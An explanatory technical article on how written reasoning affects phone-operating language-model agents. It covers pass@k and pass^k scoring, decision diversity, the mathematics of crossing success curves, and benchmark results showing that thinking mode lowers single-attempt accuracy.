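# How chain-of-thought reasoning affects an agent's reliability on one attempt and its success over many

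## Reasoning before acting, and how repeated attempts are scored

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model, a system trained to continue text, to operate other software, such as phone apps, a web browser or a file system. The agent receives the user's instruction and the current screen, outputs an action such as a tap or a swipe, and then receives the next screen. Each choice of action is a step, and most tasks take several. Many current models can also write out their reasoning before they act. This text, the reasoning trace, takes time and computing power to produce, and the usual justification is that it leads to a better action.

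Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, found that written reasoning made phone-operating agents less likely to succeed at a step when they had one attempt, but more likely to succeed when they had eight. How general this reversal is, and how useful it is to someone using an agent, depends on the model, the task and what counts as success.

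In one example, the task is "Search for hotels in London", and the phone already shows search results, with the query still in the search bar. On this screen the agent, a model called GUI-Owl-7B, pressed Enter in one run, scrolled down the results in another and tapped the search bar in a third. The scroll matched the recorded action and counted as correct, while Enter counted as wrong. Yet the reasoning traces before Enter and before the tap were nearly the same. In both, the agent noted that the bar already held the query and that the next step was to run the search.

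The runs differ because the software samples each next token (a word or piece of a word) at random, using probabilities that the language model assigns. A setting called temperature, T, controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely token. A token that the model scores z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T), so a low temperature favors the highest-scoring tokens, and at zero the software always picks the top one. Developers recommend quite different values. Qu and colleagues ran the agents UI-TARS-1.5-7B at its default of 0.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B at 1.0. Each token becomes part of the text that the model continues from, so an early draw in a long trace can change everything after it, including the action.

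Setting the temperature to zero is not enough to make an agent repeat itself exactly. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) also needed batch-invariant inference for their deterministic condition, so that other requests on the same server could not alter the result. The device can vary too. An attempt is therefore one independent sample of the agent's behaviour, either on a single step or on a whole task.

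### How written reasoning reached agents

The practice of having models write out their reasoning dates from 2021 and 2022, and the models in those experiments are long out of date. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" when adding long numbers or working out what a program does. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to write out their working without further training. Standard prompting at the time showed the model a few questions with only their answers, and Wei and colleagues added the working before each answer. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the working is that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. Given eight such examples, a large model also wrote out working for new questions,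 and it did much better on hard arithmetic problems. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of the working, or gave the working only after the answer, it scored about the same as with standard prompting. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes later work in which the instruction "Let's think step by step" was enough without any examples.

These models answered questions and did not act on anything. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) combined reasoning with acting by letting an agent write text, which they call a thought or a reasoning trace, as well as take actions such as a search or a click. A thought does not change the environment or return an observation. It only adds to the text from which the model generates the next action. In question answering, the agent wrote a thought before every action; in longer games and shopping tasks, the model determined where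 thoughts appeared. For comparison, they removed the thoughts from the same example runs to produce an agent that only acts.

The reasoning agent did better than the one that only acted, but the explanation was disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test tasks rather than to the alternation of thoughts and actions. People were therefore already debating whether reasoning helps an agent act when reasoning traces still came from prompting models with examples, before developers began training models to produce them.

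### Thinking mode and direct mode

A model runs in thinking mode when it writes a reasoning trace and in direct mode when it does not. The direct mode used for comparison can be the same model with reasoning switched off or a separately trained model that works without it.

The simplest way to turn reasoning on or off is to change the prompt. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B, Qu and colleagues used a prompt whose output format has a "Thought" line above an "Action" line, and for direct mode they removed the "Thought" line and its accompanying notes. Other models have a switch in the chat template, the fixed frame of markers that software puts around a conversation before the model processes it. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes models trained on examples with and without reasoning traces. In thinking mode, such a model writes its trace between an opening and a closing marker. *Does self-distillation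 improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that when the user sets `enable_thinking` to False, the software inserts the two markers with nothing between them. The model then goes straight to its response because its training contained that pattern.

Developers control reasoning in different ways. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) lists a setting for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash that takes the value "chat" or "thinking", while the template of GLM-4.6V-Flash appends "/nothink" to the user's message. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) uses a cruder method called NoThinking as a baseline, in which the software fills in a ready-made trace that reads "Okay, I think I have finished thinking."

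Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct are one example of a separately trained pair. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) counts five released pairs in which both models share a family and size. The two models in such a pair have had different training, so a gap between them may come from that training rather than from the reasoning text. Turning reasoning on and off in a single model gives a cleaner comparison because the weights (the numbers that training has set) stay the same, although training may still have favoured one mode.

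Models can still reason in direct mode. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, examined what models write before the final answer when thinking is off, and used a second model to judge whether that text contains an inference. On open-ended questions, 99.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's responses contained one, written as part of the ordinary answer. Across models, this was less common on multiple-choice questions and least common on yes-or-no questions. The study tested question answering rather than phone tasks, and an agent that must output one formatted action presumably has less room to reason. Still, anyone comparing the two modes should check the outputs for reasoning as well as the thinking setting.

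### Scoring one attempt and several

Suppose an agent succeeds at some task with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. Three measures describe it:

- pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is p.
- pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)^k.
- pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, is p^k.

With k = 1 they coincide. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, unless p is exactly 0 or 1.

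Nobody knows p, so evaluators run the agent n times, count c successes and estimate. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The standard estimates are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The first formula gives the share of all possible groups of k attempts from the n that contain at least one success. The second gives the share in which all k attempts succeed.

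Suppose the agent on the hotel screen chooses the correct action, scrolling, in 6 of 8 attempts. Then pass@1 is 6/8, or 0.75. For k = 2, there are C(8, 2) = 28 pairs of attempts. Only one pair has two failures, so pass@2 is 27/28, or about 0.96. Fifteen pairs have two successes, so pass^2 is 15/28, or about 0.54.

Putting 0.75 straight into the formulas for p, instead of counting, gives 0.94 and 0.56, both a little off. This shortcut amounts to drawing attempts with replacement, so the same run can count twice as if it were two separate attempts, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains for pass^k. The counting formulas are unbiased, meaning right on average over many repetitions of the experiment, but a single estimate can still mislead. With two failures in eight attempts, the formula puts pass@3 at exactly 1 because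 every group of three includes at least one success, yet three new attempts could all fail.

To score a whole benchmark, one computes the measure for each task and then averages the results. Pooling the tasks first can give a different answer. If an agent always solves one task and never solves another, its average pass@2 is 0.5, but calculating pass@2 from the pooled success rate of 0.5 would give 0.75. The averaged pass@k is also called coverage, the share of steps or tasks that at least one of the allowed attempts solves.

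*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the unbiased estimate of pass@k to score a model that writes short programs. Kulal and colleagues had used pass@k in 2019, but they drew only k programs per problem, which makes the results noisy. Chen and colleagues drew 200 for each of 164 problems and ran every program against unit tests, which are small automatic checks of its output. They point out that pass@k describes the best of k samples as picked by an oracle that knows the tests. A programmer with a good test suite comes close to having that oracle, but a programmer who wants one autocomplete suggestion does not, and neither does someone with eight finished hotel searches and no time to look through them. Whatever picks the sample, whether a test, a person or another model, is called a verifier, and pass@k tacitly assumes a perfect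 one.

pass^k comes from customer service. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, had agents change orders and flight bookings for simulated customers, and checked whether the database ended up in the right state and the replies contained the necessary information. They associate pass@k with discovery, where one good solution is all anybody needs, and pass^k with reliability. A shop that handles the same kind of return a thousand times cannot keep the best conversation and discard the others. On a phone, looking for a hotel tolerates retries fairly well. Paying for one does not. Milletarì and Kundu regard pass@1 as the central measure for the ordinary user, who wants the task done without having to ask again.

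### How the attempts spread at one step

None of these measures registers what the agent does when it fails. Qu and colleagues therefore look at the whole distribution of decisions at a step. They first group raw actions that come to the same thing: taps that land close together, scrolls in the same direction, typed texts that are nearly alike. Each group is a decision d, and p(d) is its share of the samples. Decision stability is the share that goes to the correct decision d*:

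stability = p(d*)

Decision diversity is the entropy of the distribution, a standard measure of spread:

diversity = −Σ p(d) log p(d)

Stability at a step is pass@1 for that step. Diversity does not depend on correctness. An agent that always presses Enter on the hotel screen, where Enter is the wrong action, has a diversity of 0 and a stability of 0.

Entropy is hard to interpret directly, so Qu and colleagues convert it to exp(diversity), which can be read as the effective number of decisions. If the samples fall evenly on m decisions, it equals m. In the earlier example, six of the eight attempts were scrolls. If the other two are both Enter, the effective number is about 1.75. If one is Enter and the other is a tap on the search bar, it is about 2.09. Stability is 0.75 in both cases.

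The figures depend on how coarsely the taps are grouped. On a screen scaled to 1,000 by 1,000 units, Qu and colleagues treat taps within 70 units of each other as neighbours and find about three distinct decisions per step on average. With a radius of 5 units, they find more than eight. They prefer the larger radius because a small one counts taps on a single button as several decisions, although the larger one sometimes merges small buttons that sit side by side.

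### Offline and live evaluation

In the hotel screen example, scrolling was marked correct and pressing Enter wrong using offline evaluation. The evaluator shows the agent each screen from a recorded path through the task, along with a history of the earlier steps, and compares the agent's action with the recorded one. The agent's actions are never executed, which makes it practical to collect the hundreds of samples on exactly the same screen that estimates of stability and diversity require.

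Live evaluation runs the agent in a working environment and checks at the end whether it completed the task. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agent?* (2025) uses both static and live evaluation, testing agents on the static benchmarks ScreenSpot and AndroidControl and on the interactive benchmark AndroidWorld.

Offline scores can be lower or higher than live ones. Offline scoring counts a harmless detour as a failure. On a real phone, pressing Enter might well have reloaded the same list of hotels, and the agent could have scrolled at the next step. But offline scoring also puts the agent back on the recorded path after every mistake, whereas in a live run a bad tap at the second step can cause the third to fail. Qu and colleagues propose a compromise, semi-online evaluation, in which the screens stay fixed but the history includes the agent's own earlier actions and reasoning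 wherever its action matched the record.

Repeated attempts also mean different things in the two settings. Offline, eight attempts at a step are eight sampled responses to the same frozen screen. In a live test, they are eight complete runs, and someone must restore the device to its starting state before each one. That is possible on a test bench, but on a user's own phone, the first attempt's messages, purchases and deletions remain when the second begins.

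## The mathematics of losing on one attempt and winning on several

At a single step, the success chance p settles pass@1, pass@k and pass^k together, as long as the attempts are independent. If thinking mode has the lower p at some step, it does worse there on all three measures, however widely its decisions spread. A reversal can therefore arise only in the average over many steps, when thinking mode has a lower p at some of them and a higher p at others. Writing E for the average over steps:

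- pass@1 = E[p]
- pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k]
- pass^k = E[p^k]

pass@1 depends only on the mean of p. The other two also depend on how much p varies from step to step.

### Uneven success wastes retries

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares two imaginary models. The first has p = 0.5 on every problem, while the second has p = 1 on half the problems and p = 0 on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. Retries don't help the second model, whose pass@k and pass^k stay at 0.5 for every k. The first model's pass@8 rises to 0.996, but its pass^8 falls to 0.004.

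Jensen's inequality covers the general case. A function is convex if its graph bends upwards, and for a convex function the average of the values is never below the value at the average. Both (1 − p)^k and p^k are convex between 0 and 1 when k is at least 2, so

pass@k ≤ 1 − (1 − E[p])^k

pass^k ≥ (E[p])^k

with equality only if p is the same at every step. Pulling p towards the middle at a constant mean therefore raises pass@k and lowers pass^k. For two attempts the relation is exact:

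pass@2 = 1 − (1 − E[p])² − Var(p)

pass^2 = E[p]² + Var(p)

Whatever a fall in variance adds to pass@2, it takes from pass^2.

A milder example in *The Retry Tax* (2026) shows that most retries go to hard tasks. An agent has p = 0.9 on half its tasks and p = 0.1 on the other half, so its first attempts complete half of them. Nine in ten of the remaining tasks are hard, and second attempts raise the total only to 59%. An agent with p = 0.5 on every task would reach 75% after two attempts. Both agents average 1.5 attempts per task, but the first needs about 2.5 attempts per completed task, compared with 2 for the second.

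Real agents differ in this way too. In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of 25 banking tasks, a Gemini agent solved 19 tasks at least once in eight attempts but none all eight times. An Opus agent solved 17 at least once and six all eight times.

### A worked reversal

Suppose, hypothetically, that 70% of an agent's steps are easy and 30% are hard. Its probability p of succeeding at a step on one attempt is 0.95 for easy steps and 0.05 for hard ones in direct mode, compared with 0.85 and 0.20 in thinking mode.

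| Attempts (k) | pass@k, direct | pass@k, thinking | pass^k, direct | pass^k, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0% | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 79.2% | 63.3% | 51.8% |
| 4 | 75.6% | 87.7% | 57.0% | 36.6% |
| 8 | 80.1% | 95.0% | 46.4% | 19.1% |

Thinking mode scores 2.5 points lower than direct mode on pass@1 but 15 points higher on pass@8. Its pass^8 score is less than half of direct mode's. Unlike in the Jensen argument, the mean of p differs between the two modes, but the formula for pass@2 separates the effect of the mean from that of the variance. Thinking mode's lower mean lowers its pass@2 by 1.7 points, and its lower variance raises it by 8.1.

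Thinking mode is ahead at k attempts when its gain on the hard steps exceeds its loss on the easy ones:

0.3 × (0.95^k − 0.80^k) > 0.7 × (0.15^k − 0.05^k)

At k = 1 the gain is 0.045 and the loss is 0.070. At k = 2 the gain rises to 0.079 and the loss falls to 0.014, because two attempts rarely both fail on an easy step, even in thinking mode.

The crossing point depends on how much reasoning helps on the hard steps. If it raises p on those steps only from 0.05 to 0.07, thinking mode trails by 0.3 points at k = 2 and overtakes at k = 3, with 75.6% against 74.3%. If reasoning doesn't help on them at all, thinking mode never overtakes. The share of hard steps matters less than one might expect. With 95% easy steps and the original probabilities, thinking mode is almost nine points behind on one attempt but ahead on three.

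In the original example, the lead peaks at about 15 points around the ninth attempt and falls to about two points by the fiftieth, because direct mode also gets through most hard steps eventually.

### How often the curves can cross

Very different values of p can produce the same average of 0.20 on the hard steps. Suppose that reasoning raises p to 0.80 on a quarter of the hard steps and lowers it to 0 on the rest. Pass@1 is still 65.5%. Thinking mode now has the higher success rate with two to five attempts, but direct mode is ahead again at six. At eight attempts, direct mode succeeds 80.1% of the time and thinking mode 77.5%, because retrying cannot help on the steps where p is 0.

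Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, found splits like this when comparing mathematics models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. One base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

Yang also proved that the two modes' pass@k curves can cross no more often than the two modes' cumulative distributions of p. A mode's cumulative distribution gives the share of its steps whose p is at most u, for every u from 0 to 1. The distributions cross once in the original example and twice in the altered one.

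A related formula from Dragoi and colleagues shows why a reversal needs any swap at all. Let G(τ) be the share of steps with p of at least τ. Then

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1.

At k = 1, every threshold τ has the same weight. At k = 8, thresholds below 0.2 account for 83% of the weight, so pass@8 mostly reflects how many steps the agent gets right at least occasionally. If one mode has a higher G than the other at every threshold, it also has a higher pass@k at every k.

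The weighting also rewards lucky guesses. Dragoi and colleagues tested a model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values, and it solved every problem when given 8,192 attempts at each. Phone screens can offer even fewer plausible choices. An agent that picks at random among three options, one of them correct, has a 33% chance of succeeding on one attempt and a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in eight. A high pass@8 is therefore weak evidence of good reasoning unless p at the hard steps is clearly above what guessing would give.

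Training can move p in either direction. Reinforcement learning often raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k at large k. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, attribute this to success chances moving towards 0 and 1. The training maximises average reward, which can rise while performance on particular problems gets worse. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a toy example of the opposite result, with an easy prompt (p = 0.86) and a hard one (p = 0.10), where almost any change that helps one hurts the other. The slope of pass@10 with respect to p is 10(1 − p)^9, which is about 3.9 for the hard prompt and practically zero for the easy one. A training step aimed at pass@10 therefore favoured the hard prompt, which raised pass@10 and lowered pass@1.

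An observed crossing may also be noise. The estimates of pass@7 and pass@8 come from the same samples and their errors tend to be correlated, so separate error bars at each k cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang instead requires a single confidence band for the difference between the curves over the whole range of k. The band must be clearly above zero at one k and clearly below zero at a larger k. Only one of nine publicly released models met this standard at ordinary limits on response length, and it no longer did after a correction for multiple tests.

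### Where the spread in decisions comes from

In thinking mode the agent first samples a reasoning trace z and then an action a. Its chance of taking that action in state s is

p(a|s) = Σ p(z|s) p(a|s, z), summed over all traces z.

The agent's overall chance of taking an action is the average of its chances after each trace, weighted by how often it writes that trace. Suppose that on the hotel screen the agent writes one of two traces, equally often. After a trace about looking through the results, it scrolls 90% of the time and presses Enter 10% of the time. After a trace about running the search, the percentages are reversed. Overall, it scrolls half the time.

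The entropy of the decisions splits into two parts:

H(A) = H(A|Z) + I(A;Z)

H(A) is the decision diversity at that screen. H(A|Z) is the average entropy left once the trace is fixed, which here comes from occasional actions that go against the trace. I(A;Z), the mutual information between action and trace, is the part that comes from writing different traces on different attempts. In the example, 0.693 = 0.325 + 0.368, so slightly more than half of the diversity comes from the traces.

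In direct mode there is no trace, so I(A;Z) is zero. Reasoning does not necessarily increase diversity, because H(A|Z) in thinking mode can be far below the entropy in direct mode. For example, if an agent chooses evenly between Enter and scrolling when it acts at once, but always chooses scrolling after reasoning, its entropy falls from 0.693 to 0. Qu and colleagues therefore had to measure whether reasoning spread the decisions of phone-operating agents more widely, and they found that it did.

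A large I(A;Z) also doesn't mean that the reasoning is good, since a trace can strongly influence the agent to choose the wrong action. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) applies the same idea to the correct answer instead of the model's answer, measuring how much a reasoning chain reduces the model's uncertainty about the correct answer.

Diversity doesn't determine coverage either. An agent that splits 70/30 between the right action and a wrong one has an entropy of 0.611, and so does an agent that splits 30/70. The first scores 70% on pass@1 and 99.99% on pass@8, while the second scores 30% and 94.2%. Entropy can also rise without affecting success, as it did on the hotel screen when the two failed attempts were different actions instead of the same one. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measures diversity in success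 chances because whole responses may differ only in which wrong answer they give.

Qu and colleagues say the reversal happens because reasoning expands the space of viable paths. For this to raise pass@8, reasoning has to make the correct decision more likely at some of the steps where direct mode rarely makes it.

### From single steps to whole tasks

If an agent must get eight steps right in a row and cannot undo a mistake, its chance of finishing is the product of its chances of success at each step. With p = 0.95 at every step it finishes 66% of the time, and with p = 0.90 only 43%. The formula has the same form as pass^8, but the eight factors here are different steps within one attempt rather than repeated attempts. The chance of finishing falls even faster with each step when p is low. In a five-step example from Wang and colleagues, p = 0.3 yields a success rate of 0.24% and p = 0.7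 yields 16.8%.

The mode with the higher average success rate per step can still complete fewer tasks, because a task's success rate is the product of its steps' rates. With the numbers from the worked example, a task of eight easy steps succeeds 66% of the time in direct mode and 27% in thinking mode. Over eight attempts at that task, the chance of at least one success is 99.98% in direct mode and 92.2% in thinking mode. If one of the eight steps is hard, a single attempt succeeds 3.5% of the time in direct mode and 6.4% in thinking mode, even though direct mode still has the higher average success rate per step.

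Coverage can be high at every step of a task but low for the task as a whole. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that separate attempts may solve separate parts of a problem while no attempt solves all of it. If a task has eight independent steps, each with p = 0.5, eight attempts at a step include at least one success 99.6% of the time, and all eight steps are solved at least once 96.9% of the time. But a complete run succeeds only once in 256, so eight complete runs include a success only 3.1% of the time.

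An agent could avoid this by keeping correct intermediate results and retrying only the part that failed. Liu and colleagues analyse a system that checks every step and retries it up to R times. If the check rejects a candidate with probability at most ρ, and at most a share α of the accepted results are wrong, then the chance of getting all N steps right is at least

[(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N

More retries shrink ρ^R but leave α as it was. To guarantee 90% success over eight steps, α must be below about 1.3%.

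The true success rate can equal this bound when no later step can repair an error that the check let through. If later steps can repair errors, the product no longer gives the chance of finishing. Suppose an agent takes the right action with probability 0.90 and corrects half of its mistakes. It then gets past each step with probability 0.95 and finishes eight steps 66% of the time, compared with 43% if it corrected none. Mistakes can also make later steps harder, by leading to an unfamiliar screen or filling the history with wrong actions, and then the product overestimates the chance of finishing. If reasoning makes an agent better at noticing its own mistakes, offline scores for single steps will miss much of the benefit.

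### Reasoning as an improvement to the policy

So far we have treated a reasoning trace as a source of variation that may help or hurt. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, develop a theory in which thinking leads the agent to a better action. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that moves between states by taking actions and collects rewards. They add a thought state τ and a set of thought actions, which change τ but don't change the environment or earn a reward. For a language model, τ is the reasoning text written so far. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, depends on both the environment state s and τ, so changing τ in effect switches the agent to a different sub-policy.

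Let v(s, τ) be the reward that the agent can expect from then on, with a discount γ below 1 for every time step that passes before a reward arrives. Policy iteration, an idealised form of reinforcement learning, computes these values and then switches each state to the action with the highest value. A thought that leads from τ to τ′ has the value γv(s, τ′), since it costs one time step and changes nothing else. Policy iteration replaces an ordinary action with this thought only if

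γv(s, τ′) > v(s, τ)

and because γ is below 1, v(s, τ′) must then be greater than v(s, τ). The agent does better from the new thought state than it would have done from the old one. When policy iteration selects several thoughts in a row, each improves on the last, and the chain stops once a further thought would gain less than the delay costs.

Thinking is useful to an agent that already contains a better sub-policy than the one it would follow by default. Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a corridor of ten positions and a reward at the right-hand end. In one thought state the agent walks left, and in the other it walks right. After one round of policy iteration, the agent first changes its thought state and then walks to the reward. After ten rounds, it walks right from either thought state and no longer thinks. They prove that, in general, an optimal policy never thinks, because thinking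 only delays the reward.

They found the same effect in a small simulation, where they trained an agent to walk to one corner of a grid on one cue and to the opposite corner on another. The agent then had to learn to visit both corners in order. It learned this much faster when it could output the cues itself. After training, it gave itself the first cue, walked to that corner, then gave itself the second cue and walked to the other.

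One experiment tested whether intermediate text raises a language model's expected reward, using sums of five four-digit numbers. All 11 models did much better with it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 5% to 96%, and that of Tulu-2-7b, which gained the least, rose from 0.3% to 28.5%. But the prompt supplied the partial sums, which were always correct, so the experiment shows that models can use good intermediate text but doesn't show that they would write it themselves.

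For an agent that operates a phone and is rewarded for correct decisions, the theory predicts that thinking raises p in every state where the agent selects a thought. If this were true of all steps, G would be at least as high in thinking mode at every threshold. Thinking mode would then win on pass@1, pass@8 and pass^8, and the reversal could not occur.

### Which assumptions decide between them

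The theorem applies to thoughts that policy iteration has selected for their higher value. Thinking mode, however, makes the agent write a trace at every step, including steps where acting immediately would have worked. In the worked example, an agent that reasoned only on the hard steps would have a pass@1 of 72.5%, better than either mode alone, and would still reach 95.0% on eight attempts. Reasoning can therefore improve the policy at hard steps while harming it at easy ones, and Qu and colleagues found that the losses fell mainly on steps where direct mode was already stable.

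Hanna and Corrado also assume that each thought action leads to exactly one new thought state. They consider this true of language models, where each chosen token is added to the text. But the software samples the tokens, so the agent may write a good trace on one attempt and a misleading one on the next. p therefore depends on the average over traces. Reasoning lowers p at an easy step if its traces, weighted by how often they occur, lead to the correct decision less often than direct mode does. Variation between traces does not by itself lower p, since the traces could range from good to very good.

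The two accounts may also define success differently. The theory defines value as expected future reward, so an agent loses no value when its reasoning leads it to another workable route. Offline evaluation, however, counts that step as a failure.

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k holds only if the attempts are independent given the step. *Bank-World* states the corresponding condition for pass^k, that every attempt is drawn from the same distribution under the same settings, and Milletarì and Kundu leave dependent attempts to future work. Attempts can become dependent by sharing a trace. If all eight attempts in the worked example reused one trace and always followed it, they would succeed or fail together. Thinking mode would stay at 65.5% however many attempts it had, compared with 80.1% for direct mode with eight independent attempts.

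Of the two traces on the hotel screen, one leads to the correct scroll 90% of the time and the other 10%, so p is 0.5. If the agent writes a fresh trace for each of two attempts, pass@2 is 75%. If it writes one trace and uses it for both, pass@2 falls to 59%, by the same Jensen argument as before, applied to traces instead of steps. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly proves that sharing one random hint across a group of attempts makes the group less likely to include both a success and a failure. If the software instead gives each of the two traces one attempt, pass@2 rises to 91%. A single attempt succeeds half the time on average in all three cases.

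## A step-by-step experiment with phone-operating agents

Qu and colleagues, from Xiaomi and Wuhan University, tested the effect of written reasoning in two stages. They first scored phone-operating agents with and without it on offline benchmarks, with one attempt per step. Then they took 3,438 steps from those benchmarks and sampled each one 512 times to see how an agent's choices varied and how its success grew with the number of attempts.

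### Benchmark scores with thinking on and off

The benchmarks are five collections of recorded phone tasks. AndroidControl, AiTZ and GUI-Odyssey are in English, while CAGUI and HyperTrack are in Chinese. Qu and colleagues created HyperTrack, which has about 16,000 tasks in 674 apps. AndroidControl has two scores because each step comes with two instructions, a high-level one that gives the goal of the whole task and a low-level one that gives the next action. An agent scores an exact match when its action matches the recorded one in both type and details, such as the location of a tap or the direction of a scroll.

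Six models could run in both thinking and direct mode. Each of the two Qwen3-VL entries is a pair of separately trained models, and the other four are single models with reasoning switched on or off. MiMo-VL-7B appears once after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate examples, and once after further reinforcement learning (RL). Numbers in the model names give their sizes in billions of parameters. The table shows each model's change in exact match, in percentage points, from direct to thinking mode.

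| Model | AndroidControl, low-level | AndroidControl, high-level | GUI-Odyssey | AiTZ | CAGUI | HyperTrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −0.8 | −1.8 | −6.8 | −4.3 | −6.2 | −8.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −1.1 | −2.8 | −4.8 | −5.4 | −7.1 | −6.9 |
| MiMo-VL-7B (SFT) | −1.8 | −3.2 | −13.8 | −9.1 | +1.5 | −5.8 |
| MiMo-VL-7B (RL) | −2.5 | −1.4 | −7.4 | −6.7 | +6.4 | −1.5 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | −9.2 | −0.7 | −4.0 | −2.9 | +0.8 | −3.7 |
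| GUI-Owl-32B | −6.5 | −0.5 | −3.3 | −3.1 | −1.4 | −5.3 |

Thinking mode scored lower in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The largest loss was on GUI-Odyssey, where the SFT version of MiMo-VL-7B scored 70.31% in direct mode and 56.56% in thinking mode. Most of that loss came from choosing the wrong type of action, such as tapping instead of scrolling, since the model's score for action type alone fell from 89.45% to 78.44%.

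All three exceptions are on CAGUI. The RL version of MiMo-VL-7B scored 67.96% with reasoning and 61.60% without, and the other two gains were much smaller. Xiaomi Research's *A Unified Toolkit for Evaluating GUI Agents* lists 4,516 steps for CAGUI, so the standard error of a difference is roughly one point. Only the largest gain is clearly more than noise. It isn't clear why reasoning helped on this benchmark. Language can't be the whole reason, because HyperTrack is also in Chinese and every model scored lower on it with reasoning.

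The benchmark scores alone don't settle whether reasoning does the most harm when there is nothing to work out. With reasoning, GUI-Owl-7B lost 9.2 points on AndroidControl when the instruction named the action (a low-level instruction), but only 0.7 on the same steps when it had to infer the action from the goal (a high-level instruction). GUI-Owl-32B and the RL version of MiMo-VL-7B also lost more with low-level instructions, but the other three models lost more with high-level ones.

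Reasoning lowered scores about as much in larger models as in smaller ones. Averaged over the six columns, it lowered GUI-Owl's score by 3.3 points at both sizes, and Qwen3-VL's by 4.8 points at 4 billion parameters and 4.7 at 8 billion. Training seems to have made more difference. MiMo-VL-7B's average loss fell from 5.4 points before reinforcement learning to 2.2 after it, mostly because its thinking mode improved. Hanna and Corrado's theory predicts a change in that direction, since reinforcement learning should favour thoughts that lead to higher reward.

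Thinking mode was not new to these models either. *Mobile-Agent-v3* (2025), the GUI-Owl technical report, describes how the developers generated reasoning traces in varied styles to train the model and checked that the traces agreed with the actions. GUI-Owl-7B still did better without thinking mode on every benchmark except CAGUI.

### Whether the recorded history is to blame

Offline evaluation could lower thinking mode's scores for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the reasoning. At each step, the agent receives a history of the earlier steps. In offline evaluation, that history comes from the recorded run and contains none of the agent's own reasoning, so an agent that normally builds on its earlier reasoning might do worse.

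Semi-online evaluation tests this. Suppose the recorded path for the hotel search has five steps, and the agent matched the recorded action at the first three but not the fourth. In offline evaluation, the history for the fifth step contains the recorded version of all four earlier steps. In semi-online evaluation, it contains the agent's own actions and reasoning for the first three steps and the recorded action for the fourth.

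The change raised the average score of eight of the nine models for which Qu and colleagues give both figures, but it did not close the gap between the modes:

| Average exact match over five benchmarks | Offline | Semi-online |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct (direct mode) | 60.39% | 62.84% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 54.98% | 57.39% |
| Gap | 5.41 | 5.45 |

For the 4B pair, the gap grew from 4.9 points to 8.2. An appendix gives the thinking model a semi-online score of 57.66% instead of 54.84%, which would make the gap 5.4. If the missing reasoning had caused the deficit, restoring it should have helped the thinking models more than the others.

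Qu and colleagues tested how an agent's own history affects its performance by replacing recorded steps in GUI-Owl-7B's history with the model's own successful steps, in 800 different mixtures. Exact match rose steadily with the share of the model's own steps. When that share was similar, replacing recent steps helped more than replacing early ones.

Semi-online evaluation does not remove other possible causes. The evaluator still returns the agent to the recorded path after every mistake and marks a workable action wrong if it differs from the recorded one. Across six models, semi-online scores tracked success in live tests somewhat more closely than offline scores did (rank correlation 0.77 versus 0.66), but six models are too few to establish that one predicts better than the other.

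### Turning 512 samples into decisions

The sampling study used Qwen3-VL-8B, GUI-Owl-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an agent from ByteDance. Its 3,438 steps came from 419 tasks, with 633 to 763 steps from each of the five benchmarks. For every step, each model produced 64 responses in each of eight rounds with different random seeds, for a total of about 1.8 million actions per model and mode. With 512 samples per step, the standard error of a step's stability is at most 2.2 percentage points.

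Before computing diversity, Qu and colleagues had to group the 512 actions sampled at each step into decisions. Suppose the samples on the hotel screen are 300 scrolls in one direction, 140 presses of Enter and 72 taps. The software first separates the actions by type, so the scrolls form one decision and the presses of Enter another. The taps are harder to group because almost no two land on exactly the same point.

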